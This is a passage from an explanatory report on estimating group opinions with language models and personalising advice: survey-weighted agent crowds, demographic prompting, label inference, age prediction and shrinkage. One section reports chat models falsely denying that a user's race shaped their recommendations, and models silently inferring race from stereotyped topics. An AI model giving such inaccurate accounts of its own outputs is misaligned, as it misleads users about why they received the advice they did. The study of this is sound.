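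Collecting fifteen examples also takes more work than it sounds, because each example is the spread of a whole group's answers to a question, and somebody has to survey a decent number of its members to measure it. The method reduces the number of questions needed but not the number of people who must answer them. It suits a developer who has rich data on many groups and can give one more group a short questionnaire. It is likely to fail when the new group is unlike all the training groups, which the developer can detect by asking a few extra questions and checking the predictions against the answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method will reproduce a group's harmful preferences as readily as its harmless ones.

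In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) replace the survey answers with advertising data, which companies already collect in enormous quantities. They trained language models on 50 million examples from about 1.5 million Meta advertisements, with tasks such as predicting which age group an ad would appeal to most. They report that these models matched survey answers better than models trained directly on opinion data. In support of the approach, they found that groups with similar advertising data tended to have similar opinions, with a correlation of 0.87 across pairs of regions and 0.65 across pairs of age-and-gender groups.

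That correlation is between groups, so it would be an ecological fallacy to treat it as evidence of how one person's clicks relate to her opinions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't make this mistake, but somebody using their models easily could. The data also partly reflect whom advertisers chose to target. The researchers adjusted for the size of each group, but that doesn't correct for targeting. If companies mostly show advertisements for care homes to women in their fifties, a model could learn that these women are especially interested in them.

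### Weighting a crowd of prompted agents

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) prompt a language model to play imaginary respondents, then adjust how much each respondent counts until their combined answers match the totals from a real survey. The method requires neither demographic data nor training the model.

To build the crowd, a language model writes up to 300 profiles from a bank of attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases. Each profile goes into a prompt, and the model answers the survey questions in that character. After every round, the program checks how varied the answers are. It then draws more profiles from the subjects that produced the most variety, and writes new ones for questions that nearly every agent answered the same way.

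A regression then chooses a weight w_j for each agent by minimising

Σ_i Σ_k (r_ik − Σ_j w_j d_j,ik)² + α Σ_j |w_j|

Here r_ik is the share of real people who chose option k on question i, and d_j,ik is 1 if agent j chose it and 0 otherwise. The first part measures how far the agents' weighted answers are from the real shares. The second part penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a small set of agents.

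Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 of the polls in OpinionQA, holding out about 15% of the questions in each. The mean squared error on those questions was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points per answer option. They applied the same weighting step to two other crowds. Profiles that a model wrote with no special instructions had an error of 0.026 (about 16 points), and profiles based on US census data had an error of 0.029 (about 17 points). Somewhat surprisingly, the demographically realistic crowd did worst, probably because its answers varied less, and no set of weights can produce dissenters if every agent gives the same answer.

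Most of the accuracy seems to come from the human data. On a poll about science, counting all agents equally instead of fitting the weights raised the error from 0.010 to 0.025. The method costs about $0.80 per survey in model fees, not counting the cost of the survey that supplies the totals.

The language model's slant also limits the method. In World Values Survey data, the error was about 0.015 for the United States and 0.014 for Great Britain, but 0.024 for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong error grew on questions where Hong Kong and American opinion differed, with the estimates leaning towards the American answers. A crowd built for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong did better overall than a crowd built for Hong Kong. But it did worse on the questions where the two places differed most, which are the ones for which a developer would want a separate figure for Hong Kong.

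The usual alternative is to fine-tune a model (train it further) on a large amount of survey data. Wang and colleagues compared their method with a model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 on about 8,400 entries from 46 countries. The weighted crowds learned from one set of topics and predicted answers on another, using fewer than 190 entries for each place. The fine-tuned model matched the spread of answers somewhat better (0.78 against 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match), but the weighted crowds identified the most popular answer at least as often (47% to 64% of cases against 43%). Fine-tuning is therefore probably worthwhile only for a developer who has a lot of survey data and needs to know the proportion of people who give each answer.

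More than one set of weighted agents can reproduce the same totals, just as many different tables fit Robinson's row and column totals, so individual agents shouldn't be treated as stand-ins for real people. If one of the surviving agents is a retired teacher, its views on elder care aren't evidence about retired teachers. A developer who wants a figure for older people needs to fit the weights to older people's totals. The method is most useful to someone who already has those totals for one topic and wants rough estimates for further questions on it. In the running example, a 12-point error could turn 60% support into 48% and make the assistant guess the wrong option.

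### Correcting a model's own estimate

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people think, but their estimates of a group's opinions may be wrong in consistent ways that a little data can correct. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam et al., 2025) asked 15 models how people would answer 92 survey questions, with and without naming a demographic group. It then fitted a regression that predicts the true share of people choosing each answer from the model's estimate. If a model estimates that 60% of people trust doctors "a lot" and the real figure is 25%, the pair (0.60, 0.25) is one data point for the regression. On a new question, the method corrects the estimated share for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1.

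The correction improved the match with real answers in 94.8% of the settings tested, by 16.3% on average. One to ten examples were often enough, each consisting of one group's full set of answers to one question. Adding demographic labels to the prompt had little effect. When models output their estimates as percentages, the average score was 80.1 out of 100 without a label and 81.1 with one.

The correction may not teach a model much about groups. As Kambhatla and colleagues describe it, the regression handles one answer option at a time and is trained only on pairs of the model's estimated share and the true share. It can learn that models overestimate how many people choose popular options, but not that older people think differently about care. In their World Values Survey results with unlabelled prompts, nine of the 15 combinations of model and prompting method had a corrected score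 of exactly 80.3, although their uncorrected scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The simplest explanation is that the correction had learned to return nearly the same spread of answers whatever the model estimated. Such an estimate can be closer to the truth on average while containing almost no information about any group.

The regional results fit this explanation. On questions about science and health, the average score for Western Africa rose from 80.6 to 89.4, while the average for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. The correction tended to help the groups that models had estimated badly and hurt those they had estimated well, though few of the differences for single groups were statistically significant.

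The correction takes almost no extra work once a developer has a handful of survey results, so it is worth trying whenever a language model supplies the estimate. The developer should then check whether the corrected estimates still differ between groups. If they don't, the pooled average would work just as well and is simpler.

### Demographic prompting

A developer without survey data can put a group label in the prompt and take the model's answer as the estimate, a method called demographic prompting. The prompt may have the model answer as a member of the group, for a member, or about a member, and researchers have often treated these as the same thing.

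In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested an early version of this approach, in which the prompt names a group. They used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, introduced each group in three ways, and kept whichever way worked best for each question. Even with this generous scoring, most models moved only somewhat closer to the named group's answers. They tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so they still represented some groups much better than others. When the prompt named no group, every model's answers were further from the American public's than those of any of 60 demographic groups. Using the national result would probably have estimated a group's opinion better than asking these models.

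In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four much newer and more capable models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The study covered 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. It used three kinds of prompt: the user mentions being from the country, the model has to answer as if it came from there, or the model is asked how someone from there would answer.

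The researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the spread of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with the plain question in English.

| Model | Told the user's country | Answering as a national | Predicting a national's answer | Distance left when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
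| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked best, and for GPT-5.4 it worked about ten times as well as mentioning the user's country. This makes sense, since "I am from Egypt" doesn't ask the model to imitate Egyptians, and many Egyptians would dislike it if the model did so. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adapt when a user mentions their country. But a developer who wants a group estimate should ask for it explicitly, as a separate step, and then decide what the assistant should do with it.

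The distances in the last column are high, and a large part of them is unavoidable because the model gave one answer to each question, which cannot match a spread of answers. Suppose 40% of a country strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. The best single answer is the median, "agree", and its distance from the real spread is still 0.267. The 0.270 that remains for GPT-5.4 therefore includes both its mistakes and this unavoidable distance. The gains are easier to interpret because the same limit applied before and after the label. They measure whether the model moved towards the middle of national opinion, which is useful for a default guess but nearly useless for the city council.

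For the council, asking models for percentages is better than counting separate answers. In the study by Kambhatla and colleagues, models that stated percentages scored 80.1 on average without a label, compared with 64.0 for drawing five separate answers and counting them.

Country labels helped most where national opinion is well known and far from the models' usual answers. GPT-5.4's largest gains were on religion and science, and three of the four models made their best predictions for Jordan. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's predictions got worse. All the models had difficulty predicting trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and missed that it is unusually high in China. Switching to the local language without naming the country barely helped any model and made three slightly worse. Models built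 for a particular language were not a solution either. On the Arabic questions, the Arabic model Jais moved away from the real answers when it made predictions, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer.

### How many labels, and in what words

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* tests every combination of the available demographic attributes on five small open models and five annotation tasks, such as rating the toxicity of comments. Agreement with human annotators was usually best with one to three attributes, or with none.

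Demographic labels helped most with toxicity. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 without labels to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using all eight attributes together was never best. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no labels, and adding race cut one model's agreement from 0.244 to 0.101. But one model rated sentiment best with five attributes, and another identified emotions best with four or five. Sun and colleagues also found that labels rarely helped with politeness and offensiveness, in a 2025 study that the paper summarises.

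The comparison is slightly unfair to the full set of eight attributes because it uses the best score at each number of attributes. There are 28 possible pairs and 56 possible triples but only one full set, and the best of 28 noisy scores will tend to beat a single one even if the number of attributes makes no difference. This can't fully explain the result, since sets of four attributes rarely scored best, although there are 70 of them. For toxicity, the full set was also significantly worse than the best prompt for most models.

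The same study found no reliable sign that the labels that best predict people's answers are also the best ones to put in a prompt. Across 25 combinations of model and task, the correlation between an attribute's influence on human ratings and its usefulness in a prompt ranged from −0.60 to 0.57, and none was statistically significant. Each correlation covered only five to nine attributes, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a developer who has measured R² for age can't assume that writing "aged 65" in a prompt will make use of it.

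The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of describing a person's race and gender to five open models, using 100 questions from OpinionQA. With the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from the group's real answers was 0.12 when the prompt was written as an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender. It was 0.14 with the other wordings, including those that only hinted at the group through a surname. Random answers scored 0.25, so for this model the choice of wording made much less difference than using the model instead of answering at random.

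Two of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, gave estimates that were worse than random. Llama was fairly good at identifying which option most people preferred, but in 88% of cases it put a probability above 0.999 on a single option, the same failure as the 99% approval rating for Joe Biden. Lutz and colleagues took the estimates from the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, which seems to be a poor method for models trained heavily to follow instructions.

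These studies don't agree on a best wording. Lutz and colleagues got no benefit from telling the model to think of a person in the third person, while third-person prediction was clearly the best of the prompts that Wedgwood and colleagues tried. The models were different, and so were the groups and the scoring. "Think of a Hispanic woman" is also not the same request as "How would someone from Mexico answer?". Until somebody runs both on the same models, developers should test several wordings for themselves. (Some wordings also produce more stereotyped answers than others, which is a reason to test for more than accuracy.)

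Demographic prompting costs a fraction of a cent per question and takes seconds, so it suits early drafts and low-stakes defaults. A developer can test it on questions that good surveys have already covered, comparing it with the same prompt without the demographic label and with the national average. If it doesn't beat both, the label isn't helping. Other warning signs are near-unanimous answers, frequent refusals (Gemini gave no usable answer to 21% of the prediction prompts in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues) and estimates that change with the wording. The value of this check depends on how closely the old questions resemble the new one, because a model that predicts national views on religion quite well may be very poor at predicting who would take in an ageing father.

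## Deciding which group a user belongs to

Suppose the developer now has a good estimate that 60% of older people would take a parent in. The assistant can apply this estimate to the woman only if it can identify her as an older person. Users can state which group they belong to, a profile or memory can store it, or the model can infer it from their name, dialect or the things they talk about.

The labels users give themselves are usually the most reliable evidence of which group they belong to, but people lie about their age to get around restrictions. A form that asks for "country" also may not make clear whether it means where someone was born or where they live, and the two differ for someone living abroad.

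Stored labels can be out of date or describe somebody else. If a user asks in several chats about her father's pension and his bad knee, a memory feature could easily record his age as hers. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) raises a related concern about ChatGPT's memory, which was then on by default. Users did not choose which facts about their identity it saved unless they went through the saved notes themselves.

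Inferred labels are harder to keep track of, because a model can infer them without any instruction to do so.

### Inference that nobody asked for

Kantharuban and colleagues sent seven chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 120,000 invented requests for advice on universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others used a dialect, mentioned something that people associate with a racial group, or included an outright statement of race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in US government statistics.

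Recommendations moved furthest towards places with more people of the user's race when users stated their race. Associations had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had almost none. Recommendations for White users changed very little in any of the conditions.

The researchers also had the user ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied this to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no sign of race. Kantharuban and colleagues report that every model's denials were misleading for non-White users, but the size of the effect varied a lot. For GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users, the corresponding figures were practically identical (11.18% and 11.17%). All seven models are now out of date, but there is still reason to distrust such denials, because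 a model's account of its earlier answer is more generated text and needn't reflect what produced that answer.

A later experiment separates what users say about themselves from the topics they bring up. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In the opening message, the user stated an age, gender, race or socio-economic status, or none of these. The user then sought advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some conversations mentioned neutral items such as bread, while others mentioned items stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

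To find out what the models had inferred, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations and predicts the user's group. The probe could also output "no information". When users stated nothing about themselves but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe classed them as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

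Asking the models directly would have missed this, because when asked questions like "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Even when users stated their group, the models sometimes inferred a different one from what they talked about. When White or non-binary users talked about things associated with another group, Gemma's probe classified them as members of that group in 56% to 74% of conversations and as members of their stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe got the user's stated gender wrong up to 38.6% of the time. The share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender also rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the genders involved.

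The probe figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. Few people bring up six stereotypes in a row, and the researchers took each reading after inserting a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which prompts the model to guess. For Llama and Gemma, the probe also tended, oddly, to class users as children when they had given no age and discussed only neutral topics. The changes in the models' answers are better evidence, and they were smaller and less consistent. The users were also imaginary, so the experiment cannot show how often such inferences would be right about real people.

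### What a wrong label costs

That error rate matters a great deal. In the running example, half of all users are older, and 60% of older users and 40% of younger users favour option X, taking the parent in. Suppose the system infers age and is right 80% of the time for both groups. Of the people it labels older, 80% really are older and 20% are younger, so the share who favour X is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

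Guessing from the label is now right 56% of the time instead of 60%. A guess without the label is right half the time, so the label's benefit has dropped from ten points to six. The variance it explains falls proportionally further, from 4% to about 1.4%. A developer who keeps using the survey's 60% will also be overconfident, because that figure describes people who are older, and the system applies it to people it has labelled older.

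The problem is worse when the group is small. Suppose only 10% of users are older and the system still labels 80% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 users, it correctly labels 80 of the 100 older ones, but it also labels 180 of the 900 younger ones as older. Fewer than a third of the people labelled older belong to the group, and only 46% of them favour X, so an assistant that guesses X for all of them is wrong more often than right. Over all users, guessing from the labels is right 56% of the time, while ignoring them and always guessing against X is right 58% of the time. A label that is accurate for 80% of users can therefore be worse than no label, and this risk is greatest for minority groups.

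Both calculations assume that the errors are random, which they won't be if the system infers age from topics. It will mislabel the older people who talk like younger ones, and those people may also have younger people's views on care. Suppose only 40% of the mislabelled older users favour X, so 65% of the correctly labelled ones do, and the reverse holds for younger users. Then 64% of the people labelled older favour X, and the inferred label predicts users' views better than their true age would.

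This seems to be the best argument for inferring labels from conversation, but it gives little reason to use the label, because all of the extra accuracy comes from the topics that people raised, which are evidence about them as individuals. A developer in this position would do better to predict preferences directly from the topics than to use them to classify someone as "older" first.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

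OpenAI infers a demographic label for a very large number of people. It began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August, users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a restricted version (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The signals include general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone is active and how long the account has existed (OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). The prediction can override a date of birth the user has already given.

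Labeling a user as under 18 activates protections, such as limits on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual or violent roleplay. The case for these limits depends on whether people under 18 should have them and whether the system correctly identifies who is under 18. It doesn't depend on how well age predicts preferences, because the limits aren't based on a guess about what most teenagers prefer.

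Protections also give the system a cautious choice when it is unsure. Suppose that exposing a teenager to unsuitable material is four times as bad as restricting an adult by mistake. The system should then apply the protections whenever the chance that the user is under 18 exceeds 20%, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. OpenAI similarly uses the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age. The system has no such cautious choice when advising the woman with the ageing father, because wrongly steering her towards a care home is not obviously safer than wrongly steering her towards taking him in.

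The system misclassifies both minors and adults. It had classed roughly 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder in March 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have also been given teenagers' restrictions, and that some of them worried that getting the restrictions removed would compromise their privacy. An adult can correct the label through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

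Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* registered accounts as adults and used them over many days in autumn 2026. The accounts never switched to the teen version, even after the testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The test doesn't measure how often the system misclassifies users, and a tester's account may lack a real teenager's habits of use. But it suggests that users can clearly state which group they belong to in conversation without that information reaching the part of the system that acts on it.

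### Which of her groups?

Even if the assistant has every fact about the woman right, it still has to decide which facts to use. Suppose 70% of older people in the country where she was born would take a parent in, compared with 45% of older people in the country where she lives now and 35% of women who emigrated without their families. She belongs to all three groups. Even if all three surveys are accurate, the first supports taking her father in and the other two support the care home.

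Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The probability we give to a single case depends on which group we put it in, and the statistics don't determine which group is right. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency within a group. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem. If the assistant treats 70% as its confidence that she would take her father in, it still needs a reason for being 70% confident instead of 35%.

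Developers are in a better position than someone who has to judge one case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual. A developer with a million users could test several groupings on people whose preferences are known and keep whichever predicts best. This policy is sensible and would reduce the total number of wrong guesses, but it helps the woman much less, because a grouping can work best for users in general and still be misleading about her.

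A traditional answer, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. The assistant would combine her labels and look up statistics on older women who emigrated from her country of birth to the one where she lives now. But as it adds labels, it very quickly reaches groups for which there are no reliable statistics.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) faced this problem in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, which compares language models' ratings of texts with those of particular groups of people. Their data, part of the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2025, distinguishes two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education. With 971 annotators and 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible combinations, each combination has about seven people on average. A share estimated from seven people has a margin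 of error of roughly 37 percentage points either way.

Seven people per combination overstates the coverage of each task, because different people did different tasks. Only 237 people rated how intimate tweets were, which is fewer than two per combination. Each text received only about six ratings, so nearly all of the 144 combinations had none for that text. Occhipinti and colleagues had already dropped the rarest categories, and they never combined more than two attributes, because narrower groups had too few annotators for a stable comparison. The attributes did not include country, and adding 20 countries would bring the number of combinations to 2,880.

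Multilevel regression can fill in the thin combinations, but the developer has to decide which broader groups it borrows from, and much of the original question about which group to use comes back in that decision. Narrow groups also need more labels to be right. If a system infers four labels, each correct 80% of the time and independently of the others, it gets all four right for only 41% of users. (Combining labels in a prompt can also make a model's estimates worse for some groups.)

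### Asking, showing the label or doing without

The simplest remedy is to ask users which group they belong to. But if the assistant can ask the woman only one question, her age is a poor choice, because even a correct label adds only ten points of accuracy. Asking whether she would want to live with her father takes no longer and is probably far more informative. Asking for a label makes more sense when the advice depends on the fact itself. For example, her country of residence may determine what care the state will pay for, regardless of what people there tend to prefer.

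If a system keeps labels, users should be able to see and correct them. Neplenbroek et al. and Kantharuban et al. both argue that people should know when a system has inferred their identity and should control how it uses the inference. ChatGPT shows users which age category they are in, but requires a selfie or an ID to change it. That requirement is understandable for a safety rule that teenagers have a reason to evade. When a label only helps guess someone's preferences, there is little reason not to take the user's word for it.

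The correction also has to change the model's behavior, and editing a profile may not do that. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried steering the model by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's activations as it generated an answer. Despite the stereotyped topics, the stated group then became the model's most likely prediction in more than 77% of conversations. When they steered too strongly, the answer contained only the group's name. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which developers building on a closed model usually don't have.

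Avoiding group labels altogether is hard. Deleting the age field from a form doesn't stop a model from inferring age. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Even without a group label, a model's answers can fit one group better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that users who gave no sign of their race got much the same recommendations as White users. Occhipinti and colleagues found that most of the 23 open models they tested, when given no demographic information, matched White annotators' ratings better than those of Black or Asian annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

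For the care question, the assistant can set out both options and ask the woman what matters most to her instead of relying on any group's default. It then doesn't need to infer sensitive traits such as her ethnicity or religion, and the law restricts such inferences in some places.

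## Combining group estimates with a person's own evidence

Once the woman has told the assistant something about what matters to her, the assistant has evidence about her as well as a group figure, and the two may conflict. The standard statistical compromise is shrinkage, which moves the estimate for a person towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less evidence about that person.

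### The shrinkage estimate

Suppose every user has a true preference between 0 and 10, where 10 means that duty to a parent should always come first and 0 means that it never should. The average in the woman's group is 5, and her own answers average 2. How far to trust each number depends on two variances:

- t² is the variance of true preferences within the group. When it is small, members are alike and the group mean is a good guess about any of them.
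- s² is the noise in one answer, meaning how much a person's answers scatter around their true preference because of mood, wording or the details of a question.

Both kinds of variation appear in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which uses data from a US health and nutrition survey. Researchers could calibrate language models to give unbiased population averages, but the models still predicted individuals poorly. The models could not distinguish between people with identical labels who differed in cooking skills or money, and t² measures this variation between people. One person's behaviour also changed from day to day with work, stress and chance, and s² measures this variation.

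The shrinkage estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (personal average) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

The best weight w follows in three steps:

1. The average of n answers misses the person's true preference with variance s²/n, because independent errors partly cancel. The group mean misses it with variance t².
2. The expected squared error of the weighted average is therefore w² s²/n + (1 − w)² t². Raising w lets in more of the noise in her answers, and lowering it lets in more of the difference between her and her group.
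3. This sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when w s²/n = (1 − w) t². Solving for w gives:

w = n t² / (n t² + s²)

If t² = 1 and s² = 2, then w = n / (n + 2). The table shows how the estimate for the woman changes as she gives more answers that average 2. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer who ignores her group and starts from a population mean of 4.

| Her answers so far | Weight on her answers (w) | Estimate from a group mean of 5 | Estimate from a population mean of 4 |
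|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

In this formula, the group mean counts as s²/t² imaginary answers, here two answers of 5. After four real answers averaging 2, the estimate is (4 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 6 = 3. Multilevel regression uses the same formula for regions, where the model's prediction counted as 25 imaginary respondents.

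The choice of starting group shifts the estimate by a full point before she has answered anything, by a third of a point after four answers and by less than a tenth after twenty. Even this overstates how much the choice usually matters. If the population consisted of two equal groups averaging 5 and 3, a within-group variance of 1 would mean that the label explained half of all the variance in true preferences. A label that explained 4%, like age in the first example, would move the starting point by only 0.2 points, and by 0.07 after four answers. (Holding the variances fixed is also a simplification. True preferences vary more across a population than within one group, so an estimate that starts from the population mean should lean somewhat more on the person's answers.)

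The same arithmetic lets us compare labels with answers. Learning a label that explains 4% of the variance in true preferences cuts the expected squared error by 4%. Learning one answer whose noise variance is twice the variance of true preferences cuts it by a third. The noise variance would have to be 24 times the variance of true preferences for the answer to reduce error as little as the label does, and nearly six times for a label that explains 15%. One fairly noisy answer about the preference itself therefore reduces error more than most demographic labels do.

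### Whom shrinkage hurts

Shrinkage minimises the average error across a group, but it makes the estimates for some members worse. After one answer, a member whose true preference is exactly 5, the group mean, has an expected squared error of 0.22 with shrinkage, compared with 2 if the system uses her answer alone. For a member whose true preference is 2, shrinkage raises the error from 2 to 4.2. If preferences follow a bell curve, shrinkage after one answer makes the estimate worse for the roughly 5% of members who are more than two points from the group mean. The system can't easily identify these members in advance, because that depends on the preferences it is trying to estimate.

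More answers quickly reduce the harm from a mistaken starting point and can also reveal the mistake. If the group mean is right, only about one member in 240 would give twenty answers that average at least three points away from it. A developer who often sees such averages should suspect that the system has put people in the wrong group, or that the group varies much more than the survey suggested.

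The formula also assumes that all n answers concern the preference in question. Forty messages about recipes and train times give the assistant almost no evidence of how the woman weighs duty against independence, so n is still close to zero for this purpose. Her remark that she moved abroad partly to get away from her family is relevant but ambiguous, so s² is large. If she says outright that she wants her father to live with her, s² is nearly zero, so this one statement brings w close to 1 and the group mean has almost no effect on the estimate.

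### What language models do with a person's answers

A developer who puts a user's labels and past answers into one prompt can't set the weight w. The model combines them in whatever way it learned in training, and it may do so badly.

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) ran an early test in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the Pew polls in OpinionQA. For each of 15 topics, they sampled 100 people, set aside a fifth of each person's answers as evidence and had the model predict the rest. The model picked the exact answer 43% of the time with no information about the person and 47% with demographics and political ideology. Adding the person's eight past opinions most similar to the new question raised accuracy to 54%.

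The relevance of the opinions mattered more than their number. The model was right 51% of the time with up to 16 past opinions chosen without regard to the question, and 53% with only the three most relevant. The eight most relevant opinions gave 52% without any labels. Adding labels to them raised accuracy by two points, while adding the opinions to labels alone raised it by seven. Opinions help because they can distinguish people who share the same labels, and this would apply to any model. Hwang and colleagues describe two Asian women, both political independents, who disagree about whether gun owners with children must keep their guns unloaded. From the labels alone, the model predicted the same answer for both and was wrong about one of them. Once it also had each woman's other opinions on guns, it was right about both.

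Models were less successful at using such evidence in a larger test. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I feel very secure these days" and recorded which ones each of 93,279 people had chosen. For 800 of these people, a model read some of the person's statements and had to pick the ones that person had chosen on questions it had not seen.

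GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics alone, 60.6% with 50 of the person's statements about their values, and 63.5% with 200. Adding demographics to the statements made no statistically significant difference. Choosing the most common answer worldwide for every person and question would have been right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4o with 200 statements.

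The value statements did contain useful information, but GPT-4o didn't use it well. Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers. A version trained and tested with demographics was right 67.4% of the time, and one trained and tested with value statements was right 73.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 65% of the time, so demographics added about two and a half points and statements about eight and a half. GPT-4o would have looked quite successful if it had been compared only with the same model given no information. These models are also old, and newer ones may make better use of a long list of statements.

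With no individual evidence, the formula gives every member of a group the same estimate. Models that receive only group labels behave similarly. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) had language models answer personal finance questions for participants in SHARE, a European survey of older people. Models given only demographics gave answers closer to the population average than models that also received other survey answers, and they rarely reproduced the wrong answers and "don't know"s that real people give. Only the models with survey answers reproduced how risk tolerance, attitudes to the future and knowledge of retirement planning interact to predict savings. An assistant advising a particular person would need to get interactions like this right.

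### When the label outweighs the person

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether to keep a demographic label. In tests on two US surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity, language models predicted a person's answer from eight of their earlier answers. The models then repeated the task with the person's demographic record added, which had 15 fields, including age, education, income and religion.

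For the median of eleven open models, the record reduced the prediction error by 3% in the first survey and 1% in the second. The gain shrank as the models received more answers. In the first survey, two models available only through their developers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, gained about twice as much from the record as the median open model. The value of a label therefore depends partly on the model. All these gains are small, and they come from many more labels than the age and country the assistant has.

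Wang, Shan and Ku then replaced each person's record with someone else's but left the person's own eight answers in the prompt. In the real data, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the researchers grouped the median model's predictions by the income in the prompt, the gap was 51 points. When they grouped the same predictions by people's actual incomes, the gap was only 2 points, so the false record had almost completely determined the predictions despite the eight true answers.

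This test is somewhat unfair, since a model has no reason to doubt the income in its prompt. A statistical model fitted to people's real answers also followed the false labels, but it made better use of the true answers than the language models did. When the researchers grouped predictions by people's true labels, the statistical model reproduced 27% of the real group differences in the first survey, compared with 12% for the median language model. An ideal combination would give the answers more weight than these language models did.

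The result matters most when the system has inferred the label. If an assistant wrongly classes the woman as a traditional older person and puts that in its own prompt, several honest answers from her may not correct the mistake. In the shrinkage formula, however, the effect of a wrong starting point fades at a known rate. Developers who want a language model to behave this way need to test for it, which they can do easily by swapping labels between users while keeping their answers fixed.

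### Summarising a person as a value profile

A user's history soon becomes too long and too varied to put in every prompt. A shorter substitute is a value profile, a description of one person's values. It can come from a questionnaire, or a language model can write it from the person's past answers.

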